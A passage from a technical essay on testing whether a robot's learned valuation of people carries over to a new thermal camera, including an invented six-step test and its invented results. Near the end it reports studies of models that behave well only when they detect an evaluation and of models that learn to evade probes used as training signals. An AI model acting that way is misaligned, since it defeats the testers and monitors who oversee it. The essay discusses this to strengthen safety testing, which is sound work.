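Here z is the unit's activation and y is the network's score for the noun. If z is 3 and raising it by 1 would raise y by 0.2, then g is 0.6, which is roughly how much y would fall without the unit. The researchers also worked out which words each unit makes more likely. For example, one unit in layer 14 responds to horses in pictures and makes "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely. Most of the high-scoring units were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

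Ablating 6,400 of the top-scoring units, about 1.4% of the units of this kind in GPT-J, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Ablating the same number of random units in the same layers had almost no effect. This difference is partly expected, because the score g already estimates the effect of removing a unit. The better evidence for reuse is that GPT-J's weights never changed, so the unit's connection to the word "horses" came from text, and the matrix learned to produce vectors that activate the unit. But about half of the high-scoring units did not clearly promote English words, and the main experiments did not test whether a written sentence about a horse activates the same unit.

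### Heat, depth and sound in a shared space

Few thermal images or depth maps come with captions, so *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) linked them to text through photographs. The researchers froze CLIP-style image and text encoders and trained new encoders for thermal images, depth, sound and motion sensors. Each new encoder learned to place its input near the photograph or video recorded at the same time. Because photographs already lay near their captions, the researchers could classify thermal images by comparing them with text, even though the thermal encoder was never trained on text.

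| Input | Task | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal images | Person or no person | 63.4% | 50% |
| Depth images | 10 kinds of scene | 54.0% | 10% |
| Sounds | 50 kinds of sound | 66.9% | 2.75% |

The result for people was the weakest, covering only 27% of the distance between guessing and perfect accuracy, compared with 49% for depth and 66% for sound. The thermal training set was so small that the researchers repeated it 50 times. As with value scores, the cosines don't guarantee that a photograph's similarity to its caption carries over to the thermal image. If a thermal image has a cosine of 0.8 with its photograph and the photograph has a cosine of 0.3 with its caption, the cosine between the thermal image and the caption can lie anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81.

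In a demonstration that bears more directly on valuation, the researchers took a detector that finds whatever object a text embedding describes and replaced that embedding with one for the sound of barking. The detector located the dog without retraining. So a component that learned to use embeddings from one modality can sometimes use them from another, and a critic that takes its input from a shared space might do the same. But the researchers showed selected examples and did not measure how often the swap works.

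*LanguageBind* (2023) aligned infrared, depth and sound directly with language instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TMT*, argue that both methods tend to lose information specific to infrared because they force it to match other modalities. A thermal image can show that someone has just been sitting in a chair because the chair is still warm. A photograph doesn't show this, so training the thermal encoder to match the photograph does not favor keeping that information.

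To avoid the loss, Wang and colleagues took CLIP's text embedding for a general description of visible-light images and subtracted its embedding for a description of infrared images. During training, they added this difference to each infrared image's embedding and trained the encoder to make the sum match the embedding of the paired photograph. After training, they used the encoder without adding the difference. It correctly classified an average of 48.9% of images across four infrared datasets, compared with 43.5% for an encoder trained with ImageBind's method on the same pairs.

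Better recognition of this kind could make valuation transfer less well. Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for "human" and one for "visible light", and a photograph of a worker is (1, 1). If the added difference is (0, 2), the encoder learns to map the matching thermal image to (1, −1). The "human" entry is unchanged, and the embedding still shows that the image is infrared. A readout with weights (0.5, 0.3) gives 0.8 for the photograph but 0.2 for the thermal image. Forced alignment would have given 0.8 for both.

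### People in thermal images, radar and lidar

Many current VLMs accept thermal images without a new encoder, as pictures in grey or false colour. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them on tasks that included counting the people in thermal street scenes from two public datasets, LLVIP and FLIR. The table gives the average error per image.

| | LLVIP | FLIR |
|---|---|---|
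| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.17 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.89 | 3.55 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on thermal images | 0.55 | 1.85 |
| InternVL 3, 38 billion parameters | 0.48 | 2.93 |
| Human annotators | 0.30 | 1.73 |

Errors were largest in crowds, and both models and humans did almost perfectly when people were few or stood well apart. This is encouraging for a robot in an aisle with one worker. But the robot's makers need to know how often a model misses the only person in a scene, and an average counting error doesn't measure that.

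When Shrivastava and colleagues asked for the temperature of a body part, two models sometimes answered 37°C whatever the image showed. They had apparently recognised a body and given the textbook value instead of using the image to estimate the temperature. Reusing a concept from text can thus produce plausible answers that contain almost no information from the sensor.

A dedicated thermal encoder helps mainly when a colour image is also available. Thushara and colleagues compared their adapted model with the original on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.0% with both images, but only from 81.2% to 82.2% with the thermal image alone, where an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.3%. In a single example, a night scene, the adapted model found a person on the path whom the original had missed.

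Radar records even less of a person's appearance. In *Can Language Models Understand mmWave Data?*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote out the position, speed and signal strength of each radar point as text instead of using an encoder. They then asked language models multiple-choice questions about what someone was doing. GPT-5 got 26.6% right, or 38.4% with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The questions already imply that a person is there, so the scores do not measure whether the models can detect one. The wording of the questions may also activate a model's feature for people, whatever the radar recorded.

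Training on the sensors works much better. *HoloLLM* (Zhou and Yang, 2025) connected lidar, infrared, radar and WiFi signals to a language model and improved its accuracy on human behaviour by up to 30%. *OmniSenMo* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the human skeleton as a common format for colour, depth, lidar, radar and WiFi. Each sensor's encoder outputs one token for each of 17 joints in a fixed order, so the token for the left wrist, for example, is always in the same position. With all five sensors, the system recognised 69.2% of actions that were missing from its real training data, compared with 42.8% for HoloLLM.

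This design rebuilds the concept of a human as a set of moving joints. All the sensors share this format, as a tester would hope, but it has no obvious way to represent an empty aisle, because each encoder outputs 17 joints whatever it receives. The system also learns to predict a missing sensor's features from the other sensors, so a critic that used the colour camera's features could still receive an estimate of them in the dark. A tester who found a strong human signal in the dark would have to check that it came from a real person and not from the system filling in a body.

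### Touch and sound in a robot's actions

Most of these systems answer questions or describe movements. In *Beyond Sight*, Jones, Mees and colleagues (2025) tested whether new sensors change what a robot does. Their method, FuSe, starts from Octo, a network already trained to control robots from camera images. They added a microphone and put touch sensors on the gripper, then trained the whole network on about 27,000 demonstrations in which people controlled the arm remotely.

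When they trained the network only to imitate the demonstrations, it relied on the cameras and ignored the new sensors. They therefore added two losses:

L = L_imitation + L_contrast + L_description

The contrastive loss pulls the network's embedding of its sensor readings towards that of a matching instruction, which may mention how an object looks, feels or sounds. The description loss trains the network to generate such an instruction from the sensor readings. The full method raised success rates by more than 20% over every alternative tested. Its advantage over training with cameras alone was clearest when the robot took objects out of a paper bag, where the cameras captured little.

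Connecting a sensor to language helped more with reaching the right object than with grasping it. When the objects in the bag looked alike, adding a description of touch to the instruction raised the share of attempts that reached the right object from 30% to 55%, but successful grasps rose only from 25% to 30%.

None of the tasks involved people, but the failure of plain imitation suggests how a warehouse robot could go wrong. If its colour camera was enough to avoid every worker in the training data, training did little to teach it to avoid workers using the thermal camera. In the dark, it might still rely on a colour image that shows nobody, even though another part of the network could describe the worker from the thermal image.

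Jones and colleagues also had a robot use its own description as an instruction. It pressed an unfamiliar button, described the sound in words, and then followed those words to find a button with the same sound. A robot could similarly turn a thermal detection into the sentence "A worker is standing in aisle 4" and feed it back into the network. The input would then be text, like the data from which the network learned its valuation. But generating the sentence takes time, and it helps only if the robot writes it without being asked.

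### What each method changes

These systems attach a sensor in three main ways, which differ in what they leave intact.

| Method | Human feature | Valuation readout |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter into a frozen network | Reused if the adapter learns to activate it, otherwise bypassed | Weights stay the same, but the inputs are new |
| New encoder aligned to a shared space | Rebuilt inside the encoder, then reused from the embedding onwards | Weights stay the same if the rest of the network is frozen |
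| Retraining the whole network | Reused, altered or replaced | Can change for the old sensor as well as the new one |

With an adapter, much depends on what its training rewarded. Thushara and colleagues add thermal information to each colour token R as follows:

R′ = R + α ΔR

ΔR is the thermal contribution and α is a gate between 0 and 1. If ΔR would add 1 to the human score and α is 0.3, the score rises by 0.3. That might be enough for a correct answer but too little for a readout with a higher threshold. The contribution also depends on the prompt, by design, and removing this dependence lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 82.3%. So a robot with such an adapter might use much more thermal evidence when someone asks "Is anyone in the aisle?" than when it is told to take a box to a shelf. A test with only questions about people would miss this difference, so the tester has to measure the human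 feature under the instructions that the robot will receive at work.

Aligning a new encoder avoids this problem if the encoder processes the image without the prompt. But it helps only components that take the final embedding as input. A critic that uses an earlier layer of the original image encoder receives nothing from the thermal camera, because the thermal image never passes through that layer. Connecting the critic to the corresponding layer of the new encoder would not solve this, because the training aligned only the final embeddings.

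Retraining can damage valuation that used to work. Jones and colleagues found that too much training on robot data appeared to harm one model's understanding of language, and a robot's caution around people could suffer in the same way. The tester therefore has to repeat the colour camera tests after retraining. But retraining is the only one of the three that can repair a readout that responds wrongly to thermal images. For that, the training has to include choices in which a person's safety matters, such as demonstrations of a robot giving way to workers in the dark, and not just more pictures with people labelled.

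### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a general reason to hope that networks will reuse their concept of a human. It holds that the physical world can be summarised efficiently in certain ways, and that different minds tend to arrive at the same summaries. AISafety.info gives the example of a wheel, which has more than 10²⁶ atoms but affects distant things through only a few properties, such as its shape and rotation. Any system that deals successfully with wheels benefits from learning those properties. If "human" is a summary of this kind, systems that perceive people by light, heat or radar should all learn something like it, and a new sensor would only have to be connected to the existing concept.

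*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys evidence that networks trained separately on different modalities organise concepts similarly. For example, an image model and a language model may both represent cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks. One experiment described in the paper matched pictures with words using only these patterns of similarity, without any captioned images. The method classified 51.1% of pictures correctly among ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing.

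Ramidi and Scharp accept that the similarity is real but doubt that it reflects a universal structure. It could come from the training methods or from the fact that people on Earth produced all the data. The thermal datasets have the same limitation. People assembled LLVIP and FLIR to study pedestrians and traffic, so these datasets help an encoder find the category "human" in a way that raw footage from a warehouse ceiling might not.

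The main objection is that a sensor may not be able to distinguish people from other things. If a worker and a portable heater produce the same thermal image, training on single images cannot teach the network to separate them. The best concept the network can learn is then something like "warm upright shape", which is coarser than "human". The concept can also be too narrow, because a worker in heavily insulated clothing may hardly show up.

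A coarse concept can make a robot endanger people even if it values them exactly as before. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for hitting a person, 5 for a detour and zero for hitting a heater. If 80% of warm upright shapes are workers, driving on has an expected penalty of 80, so the robot makes the detour. In a building full of heaters, where only 2% of the shapes are workers, the expected penalty is 2 and the robot drives on. It does so because the sensor gives it too little information, though its makers might conclude that it had stopped valuing people in thermal images. The remedy would be a better sensor or a rule that treats every warm shape as a person.

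Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that a sensor provides more information than a single image shows. Readings over time also capture movement, which can distinguish a walking person from a heater. Guo and colleagues' system recognised unfamiliar actions better without a colour camera than HoloLLM did with one, so sensors that miss faces and clothing can still support a detailed concept of a human body in motion. This argument is weaker for a worker who is lying still.

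AISafety.info also allows that one human concept may correspond to several natural abstractions, and that human values may depend on natural abstractions without being natural abstractions themselves. "Human" could correspond to a warm living body, a body that moves in a certain way, or someone who can speak and make plans. A colour camera in a busy warehouse supplies evidence for all three, and nothing in training makes the robot distinguish between them. A thermal camera may supply good evidence only for the first. If the robot learned to be cautious only around people who move and react, a worker who has collapsed in the dark could activate a feature that correctly detects warm bodies without affecting the robot's route.

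## A worked test, and what a pass would show

In an invented example, a warehouse robot's makers connect a thermal camera through an adapter and leave all other weights unchanged. The robot's critic receives the VLM's activations and a proposed route, and estimates the route's total penalty. When the robot sees a worker three steps ahead in a photograph, the estimated penalty for driving at the worker is about 73 points. The longest detour in the building has a penalty of 50. The robot therefore goes around a worker as long as the estimate from the thermal image is above 50 points, or 68% of the estimate from the photograph.

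A tester can check this robot in six steps. The tester writes down the pass marks before recording the final images, to avoid the temptation to choose the layer or threshold that gives the best result. Both the robot and the results below are invented.

| Step | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matched scenes | People who see only the thermal images find the worker in at least 297 of 300 | 300 |
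| 2. Human feature in photographs | Area under the ROC curve of at least 0.99 on new people | 0.997 |
| 3. Sharing | Area of at least 0.98 on thermal images with the same direction, and at least 0.95 for every posture and distractor | 0.990, lowest 0.96 |
| 4. Patching | A human score copied from the other modality has at least 80% of the effect of one from the same modality, and a random direction has at most 10% | 88% and 3% |
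| 5. Value scores | In all 300 scenes, driving at the worker costs at least 80% as much in the thermal image as in the photograph | Lowest 83% |
| 6. Choices | The robot takes the detour in all 300 scenes with a worker and the direct route in at least 90% of the empty ones | 300 and 94% |

### Running the six steps

For step 1, the tester records 300 aisles with both cameras at the same time, first with a worker in the aisle and then with it empty, using a different worker for each aisle. The tester uses another 200 scenes, with other people in them, to choose the layer and compute the direction. A third set contains distractors such as mannequins and warm engines. If human viewers cannot find the worker in the thermal images, the makers need a better camera before anyone tests valuation.

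In step 2, the tester computes the human direction from labelled photographs by subtracting averages. A more elaborate probe could do worse, because *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that fitting probes without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) favours directions that predict a property but do not have the expected effect when researchers intervene on them. In step 3, the tester applies the direction unchanged to the thermal images.

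In step 4, the tester copies the human score from a worker's thermal image into the photograph of the same aisle when empty, then does the reverse. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, ran a related experiment on three models that process sound, images and text. They found three directions that together carried the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Pushing the activations along these directions in one modality made the model give different answers to matching sounds and images, while the same push in both modalities mostly preserved agreement. Two other directions predicted when the answers would differ, but pushing along them had no more effect than pushing along random ones. A tester therefore can't assume that a signal that predicts a difference between sensors also causes it.

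Patching can also create an effect that real images never produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a patched direction made of two parts. One tracked the concept but did not affect the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. Subtracting averages removes any part that stays inactive in photographs, but a part that is active in photographs may be inactive in thermal images.

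Suppose the human direction is (0.8, 0.6), where the first unit tracks body shape and the second tracks skin, and the critic uses only the second. A worker produces (0.8, 0.6) in the photograph and (1.25, 0) in the thermal image, and both score 1 on the direction. Copying a score of 1 from either image into the activations for an empty aisle adds (0.8, 0.6), so the critic receives a skin signal of 0.6 and step 4 gives a perfect result. But the worker's real thermal image has no skin signal, so the critic assigns no penalty to driving at the worker.

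Step 5 catches this failure because it uses unmodified images. The tester has to repeat it for every readout that matters, such as the comparison of routes and the emergency stop, because the effect of an offset between images and text can depend on the task. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) shows this in CLIP and SigLIP, where a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text. In a search through a mixed collection, for example, this offset sorted the results by modality.

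For step 6, the tester disables the motors and records which route the robot selects. Both cameras should be on, because in the dark the colour image will seem to show an empty aisle while the thermal image shows a worker. Good results with each camera separately do not show how the robot will act when the two images conflict. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), six models followed nearly all instructions given only as text or only inside an image. When the text and the image gave conflicting instructions, the models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the text.

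### What 300 scenes without a failure establish

If the robot fails in a fraction F of scenes, the chance of n independent scenes without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on self-driving cars, use this to work out how many trials without a failure it takes to show a reliability of R = 1 − F with confidence C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a reliability of 99% and a confidence of 95%, n is 2.996 / 0.01005, or just over 298, so the 300 clean scenes put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A common shortcut for this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety, recommends this rule for side effects that never occurred in a clinical trial and notes that it also applies to subgroups. If 20 of the 300 workers were lying on the floor, the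 shortcut gives a limit of 15% for that group, and the exact formula gives 14%.

A limit of 1% is not very reassuring, because a robot that met a worker in the dark 50 times a day and failed 1% of the time would fail about every other day. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean scenes. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

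The calculation also assumes that the scenes are independent. If the tester had recorded 10 volunteers 30 times each, and failures depended entirely on who the person was, the test would amount to 10 trials and the limit would be 26%.

Any failure in the planned scenes also has to count as failing the test. A tester who planned 300 scenes might see one failure and decide to continue to 473, the number needed for the same limit with one failure allowed. If testers do this, a robot that fails 1% of the time would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

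The limit holds only for scenes like those in the sample. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows this with a warning system designed to miss about 5% of dangers. When the training data included runs that started in both halves of a room, the miss rate stayed near 5% even if later runs started more often in one half. When the data left out one half, the miss rate rose as more runs started there. Similarly, if every worker in the 300 scenes wore ordinary clothes, the result does not apply to someone in an insulated suit.

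### Combining the four links

The internal steps support the four links from a shared feature to shared valuation. If each link has a probability of 0.95 given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. For the whole chain to reach 0.95, each link would need a probability of about 0.987.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. One part of an argument about cyberattacks had seven components, and each needed a probability of about 99.3% for that part to reach 95%. They also describe a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. For the robot, this gives a lower limit of 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80, which holds even if the doubts are related.

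The figure of 0.81 is the probability that the argument holds, not that the robot is safe. If a link in the argument fails, the robot may still value people in thermal images for some other reason. If it did so in half of the remaining 19% of cases, the probability that valuation carried over would be about 0.91.

### Whether a shared feature is necessary or sufficient

| | Valuation is the same | Valuation is different |
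|---|---|---|
| Feature shared | The critic relies on the human feature and little else | The critic also relies on something that changes with the sensor, or the feature forms too late |
| Feature not shared | The critic uses a separate human feature for each sensor, or gives people no weight with either | The critic uses only the feature for photographs |

The robot works as its makers hoped when the feature is shared and the valuation is the same. If the valuation differs, the robot can report a worker and still drive on. Wang and colleagues' questions about national values show how a model's judgements can differ between text and pictures. They asked a Gemma model whether people in Brazil would agree that a wife who earns more than her husband almost certainly causes problems. It chose "disagree" in text, but when given two pictures it chose the one showing tension. Nobody checked whether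 the two answers relied on a shared feature, so the example shows only that the judgements differed.

A robot can value people equally with both sensors without having a shared feature for them. If training rewarded it for sparing people whichever sensor it used, the critic could have learned to use two unrelated signals. The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues compared give this possibility some support, because even the interchangeable parts consisted mostly of different components for text and images. The overlap averaged 12% in the part that processed the question and 38% in the part that produced the answer. The same cell of the table also includes robots that give people no weight with either camera, so a tester has to confirm that the robot values people in photographs before testing whether this carries over.

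When neither the feature nor the valuation is shared, the thermal camera activates something that the critic, having learned from photographs, does not use. This is a serious risk for a camera added late, and training a good person detector on thermal images would not reveal it.

A shared human feature is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for valuation to carry over. But if the critic has not changed since before the new camera arrived, and it gives weight to a worker in a thermal image, the image must activate something the critic already responded to. This could be the human feature or a feature for hot machinery that the robot had learned to avoid. With the machinery feature, the robot would avoid a warm worker but might hit one in an insulated suit. For an unchanged critic, a shared human feature is good evidence that valuation carries over for the right reason, provided that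 patching shows the critic relies on that feature.

### What the check adds to testing choices

A tester could skip steps 2 to 5 and record only which routes the robot takes. For ordinary scenes this is the better evidence, because a choice reflects everything that affects the robot's behaviour, including factors the tester doesn't know about.

The internal steps are more useful for scenes that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a robot moving at full speed. A tester can record a child at a safe distance and use the critic to score acceleration, since the critic can score an action that the robot never carries out. Patching can then show whether the score depends on the human feature, as it does for adults. This is still an extrapolation, because a running child may produce different activations from one who is standing still.

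Value scores can also warn of rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Suppose the lowest ratio of thermal to photographic cost is 95% in the first 30 scenes and 83% in all 300. If it drops by 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in scenes, it will be 71% in 3,000 scenes and 59% in 30,000. Between 3,000 and 30,000 scenes it falls below 68%, the point at which the longest detour has a higher cost than driving at the worker. A record of 300 correct choices would not show this trend, though the tester would need more than two points to trust it.

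The check may also help when a system can tell that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no finite number of behavioural tests can identify such a system's values, because systems with different values can behave identically during the tests. He trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. His result also covers systems with no intention to deceive, such as a robot that has learned to be careful near the orange cones that mark a test area.

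Suppose the internal steps leave a probability of 0.81 that valuation carried over. If it did, the robot is certain to pass the choice test, and if it did not, the robot passes 5% of the time. A pass then raises the probability to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.19 × 0.05), or about 0.99. But if the robot behaves well in every test whatever it values, a pass leaves the probability at 0.81. The internal steps could also mislead the tester, because the activations are recorded during a test, and cues such as the cones could affect the critic. The tester should remove these cues from some scenes and check whether the cost changes.

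### Objections

An SAE's dictionary may not contain the signal that the critic uses, and a direction computed from labels can also be incomplete. The best response is to measure how much is missing. The tester replaces the empty aisle's whole activation vector with the one from a photograph of a worker, then, in a separate run, replaces only the human score. If the cost rises by 73 points in the first run and 62 in the second, the human direction accounts for 85% of the effect. The tester then has to find out whether the source of the other 11 points also exists in thermal images.

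If the tester edits an SAE latent instead, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error and adding only the change:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here D contains the latents' directions, and z and z′ are their activations before and after the edit.

A more fundamental objection is that the makers may train the robot to pass. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that used probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as the training signal. When the probes stayed fixed, the models learned to satisfy them completely, but a measure of harmful answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmful answers became much rarer, and the best score on a test of honesty rose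 from 0.47 to 0.75. New probes trained afterwards still detected harmfulness with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with 0.98 to 0.99, close to the original values.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that the result depends on the training method. Training on preferences between answers kept toxicity detectable, while adding the probe's score as a penalty during ordinary fine-tuning led the model to partly evade the probe. Training against a check therefore doesn't always ruin it. But both experiments concern text, and a property can remain detectable even if the critic doesn't use it. A tester should keep the final scenes secret from the makers, compute a new direction after any training, and repeat the patching.

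Even a genuine pass can stop being valid, because later training can change what the critic responds to. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes correcting this drift by continuing to train the system during deployment. It concedes that this does not work where even a few errors can cause great harm, and a robot that can injure people is such a case. It is safer to freeze the robot's weights and treat every update as a new robot. Steps 2 to 5 use stored images, so a computer can repeat them after each update without any workers in the aisles. But if the makers keep trying updates until one passes, the stored scenes gradually become training data, and the tester has to record new ones.

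### Value alignment verification

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) asked how few questions it takes to prove that a robot's values match a person's. They count a robot as aligned if its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward function, which is a weighted sum of features such as the number of collisions and the seconds of delay.

Suppose the person's weights are −100 per collision and −1 per second. A detour causes no collision and takes 30 seconds longer than driving through a worker, so the difference in features is (−1, 30). With the person's weights, this difference is worth 100 − 30 = 70, so the detour is better. With a robot's weights of −20 and −1, it is worth 20 − 30 = −10, so the robot drives through the worker. Each such comparison rules out some weights, and a robot whose weights give a positive value in every necessary comparison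 is aligned. In a simple grid world with an island, water and a goal, two questions about preferred paths were enough.

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify alignment exactly if it can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards, its value estimates or its preferences between paths. A tester who can design the environments needs only two to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many others with the same states and reward function. They also prove that no finite number of observations gives certainty if the tester can only watch the robot's actions and knows nothing else about it, because a robot that acts at random might choose correctly every time.

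The positive results assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks the best action under its own reward function. A learned critic with estimation errors does not guarantee this. The result for many environments also requires the states to stay the same. Thermal images are new states if a state is what the robot receives from its sensors. If a state is instead the actual position of everyone in the warehouse, it stays the same, but the robot must infer it from its sensors and can be wrong.

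Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features shared by the person and the robot. With the thermal camera, that assumption may not hold. Suppose the robot has exactly the right weights, −100 and −1, but does not detect the worker in the thermal image. The difference in features becomes (0, 30), which has a value of −30, so the robot drives on. Brown and colleagues reply that features can come from a trained network, that robots can learn to ask about missing ones, and that an approximate test can still be useful. In a small pilot study with real human preferences, their test was right 72% of the time.

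The six steps could be combined with Brown and colleagues' method, which has to assume that the person and the robot share the feature. Steps 2 to 5 test whether they share it through the new camera. If they do, a few well-chosen questions about routes could check how much weight the robot gives it, such as whether it would take a 90-second detour to avoid one worker.
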